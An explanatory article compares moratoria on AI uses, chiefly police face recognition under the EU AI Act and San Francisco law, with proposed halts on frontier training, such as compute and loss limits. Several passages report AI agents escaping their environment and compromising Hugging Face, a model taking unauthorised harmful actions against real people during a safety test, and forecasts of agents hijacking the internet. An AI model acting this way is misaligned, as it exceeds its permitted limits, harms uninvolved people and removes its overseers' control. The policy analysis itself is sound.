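# Moratoria on AI Uses and Moratoria on AI Development

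## What is paused: a use, a release or a training run

A moratorium is the suspension of an activity for a set time or until stated conditions are met. In artificial intelligence (AI), the word covers two kinds of rule. A use ban forbids a particular application, such as identifying faces in a crowd, but leaves the technology lawful. A development halt forbids building AI systems beyond some limit, regardless of how they would be used. Several US cities and the European Union have use bans in force. There is no binding halt on training frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. Campaigners have asked for one since 2023, and a few companies have briefly held back their own work.

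Unlike a permanent ban, a moratorium has a built-in end, either a date or a test that somebody could pass, though the distinction is less firm in practice. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog post on a 2023 debate about pausing AI, reports that one participant, Matthew Barnett, worried that temporary moratoria tend to stay in place. His examples included the ban on above-ground nuclear tests.

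A licensing system lets anyone who passes the regulator's checks go ahead, whereas a moratorium stops everyone, however careful they are. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued for something close to licensing, in which frontier models would undergo compulsory technical testing, as aircraft do under the US Federal Aviation Administration. The two can also follow one another. David Manheim, another participant in the 2023 debate, proposed a pause that would last only until a monitoring agency was ready to take over. A strict enough licensing authority can halt a field without declaring a moratorium, which is how Barnett read the history of nuclear power plants.

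### From research to use

A government or company can pause an AI system at several stages of its development and use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 assessment by more than 100 independent experts, lists the stages for general-purpose models in their usual order, though in practice they overlap.

AI development begins with research into methods and the collection of data. Developers gather text, images and other material from the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some harmful material. A pause at this stage would be a research limit, meaning a rule against certain experiments or ways of conducting them.

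The next stage is pretraining. The model is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units, and its "weights" are numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the others. The developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples. Whenever it makes a mistake (for a language model, a bad guess at the next piece of text), the training algorithm adjusts the weights a little. Developers call the size of the remaining error the pretraining loss. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge.

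Engineers measure the effort of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. If 25,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for ten million seconds, or about 116 days, the total is 10^26 operations. "Compute" on its own can also mean the chips themselves or their speed.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* singles out pretraining as particularly sensitive to policies on access to hardware and data, because it uses so much of both. A training halt would forbid anyone to start or continue a pretraining run beyond some limit. The closest examples so far have been voluntary and short. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits what its developers intend, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals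 training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). No security incident had forced the delay. In August 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

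A base model needs post-training to become useful. One important method is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for outputs they want and penalise it for outputs they do not. The reward may be based on human preferences or on an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematical problem is correct. Post-training has typically used less compute than pretraining, but during 2025 a growing share of the improvement in models came from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when answering. A halt that covered only pretraining would still allow developers to improve models in both ways, and the pretraining loss would not measure those gains.

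The developer can then use the model inside the company, before releasing it or without ever releasing it. Outsiders know little about this internal deployment. A company can also use its newest model to help develop the next one, so that use leads back to development. Anthropic has said it will try waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before applying that model to research on making future models more capable. Such a rule has the form of a use ban, since it temporarily forbids one application of a lawful model, but its purpose is to slow development. The distinction between the two kinds of moratorium is therefore least clear inside the companies that build frontier models.

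Releasing a model gives other people access to it. The developer may keep the weights and offer access through a website or a programming interface, or it may publish the weights for anyone to download. Governments have already intervened at this stage. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. Blocking a release leaves the trained model with its developer. The block has to come before the developer publishes the weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

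Sale and use are the last stages. A supplier combines one or more models with other software, such as filters and a chat window, and a customer uses the resulting product. A sale ban applies to the supplier, and a use ban applies to the customer. British police forces, for example, mostly run face recognition software from private companies such as NEC, Cognitec and Idemia, so a sale ban would apply to those companies and a use ban to the police.

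### How remote face recognition works

Remote biometric identification is the best-known target of use bans. It means identifying people at a distance by a trait such as their gait or, most often, their face.

The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) describes the software's three parts. A detector finds a face in the camera image, then straightens and resizes it, often to as little as 112 by 112 pixels. A neural network converts the resized image into a set of numbers called a template. A comparator takes two templates and returns a similarity score, usually between 0 and 1. It returns a score instead of the yes or no of a password check because light, expression, the angle of the head and camera noise make every photograph of the same face different.

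When police use the software live, the second template comes from a watchlist, a set of images of people they are looking for. If a passer-by's score against one of those images is above a set threshold, the software generates what the College of Policing's *Terminology* calls an alert. A person then has to judge whether the match is right. The UK Home Office's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) describes officers comparing the two images themselves before they decide whether to approach anyone. With a lower threshold, the police catch more of the people on the list but also stop more people who are not on it.

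Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists a deployment in Manchester city centre on the afternoon of 27 July 2026. The force ran cameras for about four hours with a watchlist of 9,919. The cameras registered 25,511 faces, and the software produced 12 alerts, or one for about every 2,100 faces. Officers confirmed 11 alerts as true, left one unconfirmed, and made six arrests. The police immediately delete the biometric data of people who do not match, but the software has to scan their faces first, which is much of what opponents object to.

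Error rates depend heavily on the denominator. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts in London's Metropolitan Police deployments in 2024–25 were true, so about one alert in 200 was false. POST also gives a false positive rate of 0.0003%, which can only be a share of all the faces scanned.

Police can run the same kind of comparison after the event. They take a face from security footage, a doorbell camera or social media and search for it in a database of custody photographs, which in the UK holds more than 16.5 million facial records. The software returns a list of the closest matches for a trained operator to examine. The European Union's prohibition depends on the difference between this "post" identification and the live, or "real-time", kind. Phones and passport gates also compare faces, but they check one person against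 one stored image, usually with that person's cooperation. A city can forbid its police to scan crowds without restricting these uses.

### The 2021 call to pause uses

*The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), a report by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (A/HRC/48/31), recommends that states ban some uses of AI and place a moratorium on others. States are not required to follow these recommendations.

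The High Commissioner recommends that states expressly ban AI applications that no one can operate in compliance with international human rights law, such as government social scoring of individuals and systems that sort people into groups on prohibited discriminatory grounds. For AI systems that carry a high risk to human rights, the High Commissioner recommends moratoria on both sale and use "unless and until adequate safeguards to protect human rights are in place".

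A separate recommendation calls for a moratorium on the use of remote biometric recognition in public spaces. The moratorium should last at least until the authorities responsible can demonstrate that they comply with privacy and data protection standards and that the technology has no significant accuracy problems or discriminatory impacts. States should also carry out a list of recommendations from an earlier UN report, A/HRC/44/24, before it is lifted. The recommendation sets no end date, so the moratorium would continue indefinitely if these conditions were never met.

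The wording differs slightly between the body of the document and the formal recommendation. In the body, the High Commissioner gives only remote *real-time* facial recognition as an example, and wants the pause to last until "it is ensured that their use cannot violate human rights", a standard that hardly any police technology could meet. The formal recommendation covers more technology, since it does not distinguish live from later recognition, but an auditor could at least begin to check its conditions.

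Neither moratorium would stop a company from researching face recognition or training better versions of it. The High Commissioner comes closest to restricting development by recommending that states have robust export controls on surveillance technology. An earlier UN call was for a moratorium on export licences.

### The 2023 call to pause training

The most famous demand for a halt to AI development dates from 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 immediately, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts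 would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The letter eventually collected more than 31,000 signatures.

The letter's request was narrower than its reputation suggests. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other AI research could continue, that products already on the market could stay there, and that only a very small pool of actors could do the training the letter asked them to pause. The letter had defined that training by the capability of the resulting systems, as "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute said that training compute, which can be measured, is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to runs above some compute threshold.

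No such pause took place, and within months the six-month version had few defenders. According to Astral Codex Ten, the organisers of the 2023 debate could not find any participant to argue for it. One reason was that most people expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so a halt on training alone might have interrupted nothing. Participants preferred a pause timed for just before AI became dangerous, a pause until regulators were ready, a complete stop, or no pause.

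The Future of Life Institute later dropped the fixed time limit. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. This prohibition is a moratorium because it has conditions for lifting it, much like those in the UN recommendations. The statement does not specify who would decide when the conditions have been met.

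By July 2026 the demand had shifted to pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, and it was coming from inside the industry. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had urged the US government to back an international framework that could slow this growth. In November, Amodei (2026) rejected stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and asked for legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves.

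### Four questions for comparing them

Four practical matters determine whether experience with one kind of moratorium is a guide to the other. The first is visibility, or whether outsiders can tell that a breach is happening. A police camera van stands in a public street with signs around it, while a training run takes place in a data centre and internal deployment may leave no public trace. The second is enforcement, or who has the power to stop a breach and what they can do to the offender. The third is competition. A company that stops training may lose its lead to one that continues, while a police force that gives up face recognition does not obviously lose anything to a neighbouring force. The fourth is who must comply. A use ban can work in one city even if every other city ignores it. The 2023 letter addressed far fewer organisations, but its signatories wanted every important one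 to stop.

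## Why pause uses, and why pause development

Supporters of use bans and supporters of development halts disagree mainly about when AI causes harm. A rule on how people use a finished system can prevent harm that comes from its use, but it comes too late if a model can do serious damage before anyone outside the company has used it. Both sides can cite real cases, so much of the dispute is about which harms matter most.

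### The case for regulating uses

One of the plainest statements of the first view is *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025), published by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. Perault compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes people who hurt somebody with a hammer, but no separate body of law governs how hammers are made. Perault makes the same argument about the internet, where American lawmakers did not regulate the protocols that carry web pages and email but held people responsible for how they used them. On this view, existing laws against fraud, discrimination and unfair trading already cover most harmful uses of AI, though prosecutors may need technical training to apply them.

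A use ban goes further than Perault's approach because it can forbid conduct that would otherwise be lawful. But it rests on similar premises: that harm happens when somebody uses a system on someone, that the same technology can be used for good and bad ends, and that a narrow prohibition preserves the good uses.

Remote face recognition fits the premise that harm comes from use almost completely. Software that compares faces does nothing to a passer-by until the police connect it to a camera and a watchlist. The intrusion begins with the scan, a mistaken stop can only follow an alert, and both end when officers switch the cameras off. It is also clear who is responsible. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who favours openly published models, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that regulating applications targets real harms and can make the people most responsible directly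 liable. Stoica (2026), in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, compares AI to people instead of tools and asks why regulators should treat it differently.

These analogies have limits, because the law restricts some dangerous work in advance. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, gives two examples in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Researchers who study dangerous pathogens and developers of nuclear technology must take strong security measures long before anyone uses what they make. Whether a hammer or a pathogen is the better comparison depends on the AI model.

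The same technology can serve good and bad ends, and this is even more true of a general language model than of face comparison. Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), says that the maker of a model can't rule out harmful uses, just as the maker of a web browser or a calculator can't. If the law made developers liable for every harmful use, Howard expects that only big companies with large legal teams could afford to build general tools.

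This premise leaves open how much harm the bad uses could do. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) describes a "Misuse-Use Tradeoff", in which measures against misuse also hinder legitimate use. It argues that limits on capabilities, as opposed to uses, become easier to justify as the potential harm grows, as other defences stop working, and as better techniques let regulators restrict a dangerous capability without restricting much else. By that standard, banning one use is enough when misuse of a technology does limited damage that others can detect and repair, but it is less adequate when the technology could help someone cause mass casualties.

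The third premise, that a narrow ban keeps the benefits, also holds well for face recognition. A city that stops its police from scanning crowds gives up some arrests but keeps the technology's other uses. Forbidden and permitted uses are harder to separate with a general model. A programmer who wants to fix a software flaw and a thief who wants to exploit it may ask for the same analysis. A ban defined by purpose would then be hard to apply, and a ban on the analysis itself would also block the programmer's legitimate use.

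*Regulating the Tool or the Trouble*, a survey of US state AI bills by the International Center for Law & Economics, found that most state legislative activity on AI does not regulate how developers build AI systems. One reason may be that laws about harms to identifiable people are easier to write.

### Harm before release

METR describes several harms that could occur before a company releases a model. Thieves could steal the weights, employees could secretly misuse a powerful model, or the model itself could pursue aims that nobody gave it, either during training or while staff are using it. Many companies' safety policies centre on testing a model before release, which does little about theft and nothing about misuse by employees or a model pursuing its own aims inside the company.

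The period of exposure can be long because frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Anthropic made its Mythos Preview model, which had advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, available internally at least six weeks before announcing it.

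The evidence on theft is mostly about motive and opportunity. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists well-resourced states among the attackers who would value model weights. The OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports that unauthorised users reached Mythos, a restricted model, through a contractor. A developer can withdraw that kind of access, but a thief who had copied the weights could keep running the model.

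The evidence is stronger for models that act in ways nobody intended. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said that the pre-release model involved was an internal research prototype, "never intended for public release". A ban on releasing models would not have covered it, and neither would a ban on certain customer uses, because it had no customers. Existing laws against breaking into computers did not prevent the break-in, because the threat of prosecution does not deter software.

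The UK government's AI Security Institute has described a similar problem in its own testing. AISI (2026) reported in October that, during a July 2026 test, an Anthropic model took unauthorised harmful actions against real people outside the test, although no real-world harm resulted.

Not all of these cases support a halt. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents with different causes, and that the common failure was a lack of monitoring. If so, the remedy is better-run tests. METR's recommendations are also mostly about how to develop models: testing for dangerous capabilities earlier, securing the weights before building anything more powerful, monitoring internal use, and telling the public more. The only one that resembles a halt is that companies should avoid developing models their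 safeguards cannot handle.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) takes a position between the two camps. It argues that rules for models and rules for uses may both fail to address the most worrying risks of frontier development, and that the law should instead regulate large AI developers as companies, much as American law regulates banks and insurers. Such a regulator could examine a company's internal conduct without forbidding any use or training run. The risk of harm before release is therefore a good reason to regulate development, but the case for stopping it needs a further argument.

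### Copies, users and training runs

One argument for pausing development is that training is hard to undo. METR points out that a company can end the risk from outside users by withdrawing a model from the public, and the risk from internal use by stopping that use. If the company only stops training, the weights it has already produced can still be stolen. Halting before the training run avoids this problem.

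The strength of this argument depends on how well the developer guards its files. A developer that holds the only copies of a model can still contain it. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. Once someone else has a copy, the damage depends on what else they need to use it. Nobody can recall copies of face recognition software either, but scanning a city's crowds also requires cameras in its streets, which officials can take down. Someone with a language model's weights needs only enough chips to run it, and those can be anywhere.

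Advocates of halting development also argue that a halt would be easier to enforce, because very few organisations can train a frontier model, while a huge number of people can use one. Under a complete ban, inspectors would only have to establish that no large training run was taking place. If some development were allowed, they would also have to judge whether each run was safe, and rival governments would have to agree on the test.

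Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a 2023 reply to the Future of Life Institute's letter, disputes that a halt would be simple. Data and computing power are easy to obtain and have many lawful uses, unlike uranium and centrifuges, which are scarce and have few uses. The article predicts that a US moratorium would rely on companies reporting on themselves, and that violations would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower. This objection weakens the idea that enforcement would be easy because few actors are involved.

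The number of users can be a misleading guide to how hard a ban on use is to enforce. A ban on police face recognition applies to a handful of forces, all of them public bodies, so it may be much easier to enforce than a halt on training. A developer that keeps a model's weights and sells access can also enforce a rule on all its customers at once, by filtering requests and closing accounts. Policing use becomes very difficult when the weights are public or stolen, because then no company controls access to the model.

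### Why loss of control is a different case

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they can no longer correct or stop it. The argument for use bans fits this risk badly, because a use ban has to specify a forbidden act and who might commit it, and here nobody chooses the harmful act. The developer may be doing something lawful, such as giving the model a difficult test, and the same session may be both the beneficial use and the dangerous one. Perault and Howard both rely on liability after the fact, but that works only if the damage is small enough for a court to remedy.

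In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) uses the Hugging Face incident to argue that the damage could become much larger. The agents in that incident attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worries that within 6–12 months a similar group of agents, more capable but no worse behaved, could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a forecast by the head of a company that sells such models, and nothing close to it has happened.

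The forecast shows that a case for a halt has to assume that greater capability would turn a contained incident into an uncontained one. If so, a limit on capability addresses the cause, provided that regulators can measure capability well enough to set one. If the main cause is careless testing, as Martin's comment suggests, a halt on new training would leave today's models running in the same badly monitored conditions.

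### The cost of delay

The most direct objection to a development halt is that it would delay the benefits of AI. Brookings lists drug development, medical diagnosis, weather forecasting, education and access to legal services, and adds that large systems will have benefits nobody can foresee. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

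Most proposals to pause development would leave existing models available, so the loss would be the extra benefit of models not yet built, for as long as the pause lasted. A rough calculation shows why some people accept this loss. Suppose better AI would bring the same benefit every year for the next hundred years, unless a catastrophe at the start ended everything. A one-year pause would give up one of those hundred years of benefit, so it would break even if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about one percentage point. Over a longer future, a smaller reduction would be enough. But the calculation gives a cure next year the same value as a cure the year after, even though some patients will not live to see the later one.

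It also assumes that the pause would reduce the risk, which depends on how people use the time. Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying alignment with them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now describes current models as a rich source of insight, and believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, argued that alignment research suffers if researchers can study only older models. Both views imply that a pause is worth more once researchers have models that show the problems they want to solve, and that a very early pause may be wasted.

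A long halt is also risky if the world is dangerous without AI. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, guessed that there is about a 20% chance of AI destroying the world, but a more than 50% chance of civilisation ending or seriously declining within a century if AI never arrives. He therefore accepts short, carefully designed pauses but worries about indefinite ones.

### The build-up during a pause

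A pause could also make progress more abrupt once it ended. AI improves partly through better methods and partly through faster, cheaper chips. A halt on large training runs might slow work on methods only a little, since researchers could still test ideas on small models, and it might not slow chip improvements at all. When the halt ended, every company could use several years' worth of better chips and methods at once, which people in the field call an overhang. Developers could then have less chance to find and fix problems in moderately capable models before very capable ones appeared.

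The size of the jump depends heavily on the length of the pause. Suppose that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. It would grow by only about 15% during a six-month pause, but sixteenfold during a ten-year pause. The full build-up would be larger in each case, because companies would also have time to buy more chips and methods would improve.

Fewer chips might build up during a halt that companies expected to last, because they would have one less reason to buy them, although they would still want chips to run existing models. Governments could also restrict chip production, but this would be a much broader measure, because the same kinds of chip are used for games, science and ordinary business. Or they could lift the halt gradually, raising the limit on training compute so that each new model was only modestly stronger than the last. That would work only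 if the authority that had imposed the halt kept its power while impatient companies waited with idle hardware. Matthew Barnett feared that an indefinite pause would lead either to a sudden collapse, with the whole build-up released at once, or to ever harsher international pressure to keep it going.

Pacing largely avoids an overhang, because developers keep training and meet new problems gradually. The risk of an overhang is therefore an argument against long halts that end suddenly, and a much weaker one against a short halt or a slower pace.

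### Who would hold the power

Barnett's harsher pressure leads to another objection, about the authority a global halt would need. As chips and methods improve, the same model takes less hardware to train. An enforcer that at first watched only giant data centres would later have to watch smaller ones, and eventually perhaps ordinary computers. Belrose thought that most treaties of this kind fail, and that a successful one would involve some degree of global tyranny.

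David Manheim replied that most treaties do some good but fall short of their goals, and that none has produced a global tyranny. He cited the successful bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten also thought the fear of world dictatorship silly, because when global treaties fail, it is usually because countries don't sign them or because they don't work. He suggested that the public might support a ban on frontier training but would turn against it once it interfered with their laptops.

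This last reply to the fear of tyranny is also a concession that a very long halt would probably break down. Supporters of a halt of a few years can accept that, because frontier training may still need large, conspicuous facilities during that time. Supporters of a permanent halt have to choose between intrusive enforcement and eventual failure.

Power could also become concentrated in companies. Quintin Pope, another participant in the 2023 debate, considered centralised power the biggest threat from AI, because AI systems may serve a dictator or a corporation more loyally than human subordinates do. He opposed rules that would concentrate AI in a few large, supposedly safer companies. Perault likewise argues that large firms can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance but start-ups cannot, an argument that also serves the interests of an investor in start-ups. In *Who Should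 Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and notes that Amodei proposed slowing down while his company was winning the race.

How much this matters depends on how the rule is designed. A limit set at the frontier would restrict the largest companies first and leave most start-ups unaffected, though it might also protect the leaders from being overtaken. Unrestricted development carries a similar risk. METR warns that highly capable models could give the companies that build them immense power, with a few people deciding in secret how to use it.

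### What a use ban leaves in place

The main objection to use bans is that they leave the capability available to other users. If a city forbids its police to use face recognition, the supplier can still sell the software to a neighbouring force or a shopping centre. If the council later repeals the ban, the police can buy a better version than the one they gave up. Supporters would answer that the capability has to remain available for the good uses to continue, and that lawmakers can extend the ban to other users as needed.

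That answer is reasonable where each breach does limited harm, but much less so where one breach could be a disaster. Suppose a million people have access to a dangerous capability, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of using it for a catastrophic purpose despite a ban. The probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. A use ban that all but one person in a million obeyed would be a remarkable success for face recognition but could still be a failure for biological weapons.

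A development halt has a milder version of the same weakness, because it prevents more capable models from being built but leaves existing models with whoever has them.

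## How the forbidden act is defined

The best-known ban on using face recognition is in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. Article 5(1)(h) forbids using real-time remote biometric identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, unless strictly necessary for one of a short list of purposes. Police break the rule only if their conduct meets every part of that description, so each part leaves some conduct outside the ban.

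### The parts of the European ban

The EU AI Act's ban on live face recognition by police covers only its use. A supplier may still sell the software to a European police force, and the force may own it. Most of the other prohibitions in Article 5 also stop companies from selling a system or putting it into service. This ban could hardly do the same, because its exceptions assume that police already have the software. The Act also exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

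A system is "real-time" if it captures faces, compares them and identifies people without a significant delay. Limited short delays still count as real-time, so police cannot avoid the ban by adding a short wait. The Act does not set a limit in minutes. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 treat a delay as significant at least when the person is likely to have left the place where the camera recorded them. A ten-minute delay could therefore be significant on a station platform, which most people leave quickly, but not in a stadium, where people stay for two hours.

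Identification is "remote" if people take no active part in it, so the ban does not cover passport gates. It also does not cover software that counts a crowd or follows a red coat from camera to camera, because such software does not identify anyone from their body or behaviour.

A publicly accessible space is any physical place open to an undetermined number of people, regardless of who owns it or whether entry requires a ticket. Shops, stations and sports grounds qualify, but offices and factories generally do not. Prisons, border control areas and online spaces are also excluded.

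Article 5(1)(h) applies only when the purpose is law enforcement, by the police or by somebody acting for them. It does not apply to a supermarket that scans customers for known shoplifters for itself, though the supermarket must still obey data protection law, which is strict about biometric data. The article would apply if the police asked the supermarket to look for a suspect. The Act does not apply to national security work.

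Even conduct that meets all these conditions is lawful for certain purposes. Police may scan for missing people and for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may scan to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to somebody's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, present or foreseeable. They may also scan to locate or identify a suspect in one of sixteen categories of crime listed in an annex, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. The list includes terrorism, murder, environmental crime and sabotage. Because national sentences differ, the same offence could justify a scan in one member state but not in another.

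In all these cases, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of someone they are specifically looking for, within limits of time and place. A watchlist of 9,919 people, like the one Greater Manchester Police used in July 2026, would be hard to reconcile with those restrictions.

A court or an independent administrative authority must authorise each use beforehand. In an emergency, police may start first, but they must request authorisation within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop at once and delete everything. Police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. The exceptions apply only if a member state passes a law allowing some or all of them, and the ban is complete in a country without such a law.

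This wording leaves room for argument mostly over questions of judgement, such as how likely an attack must be to count as "foreseeable", or whether a scan was strictly necessary when officers could have searched on foot.

### Searches of recordings

Searching recordings is the most important act that stays lawful. If police film a square on Saturday and run the footage against a database on Monday, that is "post" identification, which Article 5(1)(h) does not forbid. The Act classes such systems as high-risk and sets conditions that apply from a later date than the ban. Police searching for a particular suspect or convicted person must get authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, unless they are making a first identification of a suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. They may not run untargeted searches, with no link to a crime, the threat of one or a missing person.

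Live and delayed face recognition can use the same cameras and software to scan the same faces. The delay prevents police from using a match to stop someone on the spot, which removes the risk of a mistaken stop in the street. It does much less to protect demonstrators who worry that the police will learn their names at all. The dispute over Hungary's use of face recognition against people at banned assemblies is partly about whether such searches count as live or delayed.

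### San Francisco's broader wording

In May 2019, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors passed a surveillance technology ordinance that made it unlawful for any city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" face recognition technology or any information obtained from it. The ordinance defines face recognition as an automated or semi-automated process that helps to identify or verify someone from their face, which includes checking one person against one photograph. It makes no distinction between live and recorded images, public and private places, or serious and minor crimes. The clause on information stops the police from asking another agency to run a search for them. A department that receives a match without asking for it does not violate the ordinance, as long as it records that it received the match.

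Such broad wording leaves few exceptions to argue over, but it also banned things that nobody was worried about, such as the iPhones city staff carried, which unlock by recognising their owner's face. Within months, the supervisors amended the ordinance to let departments keep such devices if staff did not use the face recognition features.

Under the San Francisco law, an investigator only has to show that a department had the software or asked for a match. Under the EU law, the investigator also has to establish how quickly the search ran, where, and for what purpose. Neither law depends on how good the software is, so neither would need rewriting if face comparison became more accurate.

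### Total compute

A training halt needs some measure of how capable a system is, or a proxy for one, because hardly anybody proposes to stop all machine learning. The most familiar proxy is total training compute. The regulator sets a maximum number of operations that a developer may use to train any one model. Some laws already use compute thresholds for other purposes. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26. Developers that cross either threshold take on duties such as reporting and safety planning, but they may continue training.

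The developer calculates the compute used from its own records of how many chips ran, for how long, and how heavily they were used. Compute has a large practical advantage over the other measures because the developer knows roughly how much a run will use before it starts, and so should not cross a limit by accident.

The count of training operations doesn't reflect differences in data and training methods that make each operation more or less useful. It also leaves out the computing a finished model does when it answers. Developers could keep the count low by training several models separately and merging them, omitting the operations an older model used to write training data for the new one, or training a small model to imitate a large one built before the rule took effect. A careful definition can close some of these gaps, as SB 53 does by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement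 learning.

Recent disclosures suggest that the familiar compute thresholds are already too high to cover many models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), reported on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026 used under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026), cites a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A halt at 10^26 would therefore have allowed most of these models. As a reply to the post observes, the very largest may have used more, so the halt might still have stopped them.

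### How quickly a compute limit goes out of date

If a capability takes C0 operations to reach today, and better methods cut the requirement by a factor of g every year, it will take C0 × g^(−t) operations after t years. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put g at about 6. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and about 2.8 × 10^24 after two. A job that now needs 25,000 chips running for 116 days would, after one year, need about 4,200 of the same chips over the same 116 days, and after two years about 700.

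By the same arithmetic, if the limit stayed at 10^26 operations, then after two years a developer just under it could build a model that would have taken 3.6 × 10^27 operations at the start. To hold capability steady, the regulator would have to divide the limit by six every year.

Nobody knows the rate well, and small differences compound. The table shows how many operations would match today's 10^26 at three assumed rates.

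| Yearly improvement in methods | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^23 |

By the third year, the slowest and fastest assumptions differ by a factor of 37. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier paper with Ho as lead author, found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved about every eight months. The 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold reduction a year. Such estimates depend partly on outsiders' guesses about how much compute companies used. If the guesses for recent models were too high, as Kaplan's disclosure implies, methods have improved faster than estimated.

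AI systems that help with research could raise the rate, and a halt that kept researchers from trying their ideas at full scale could lower it.

### Pachocki's proposal to limit loss

A limit on pretraining loss would avoid part of this problem, because loss measures the result of training rather than the effort put into it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed this limit in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026.

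A developer measures loss on text the model has never seen by recording the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of one) that came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the first model's perplexity would be 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. If a new method lets a model predict text better with the same number of operations, the loss falls, so a limit on loss automatically accounts for the improvement.

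OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, measured on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

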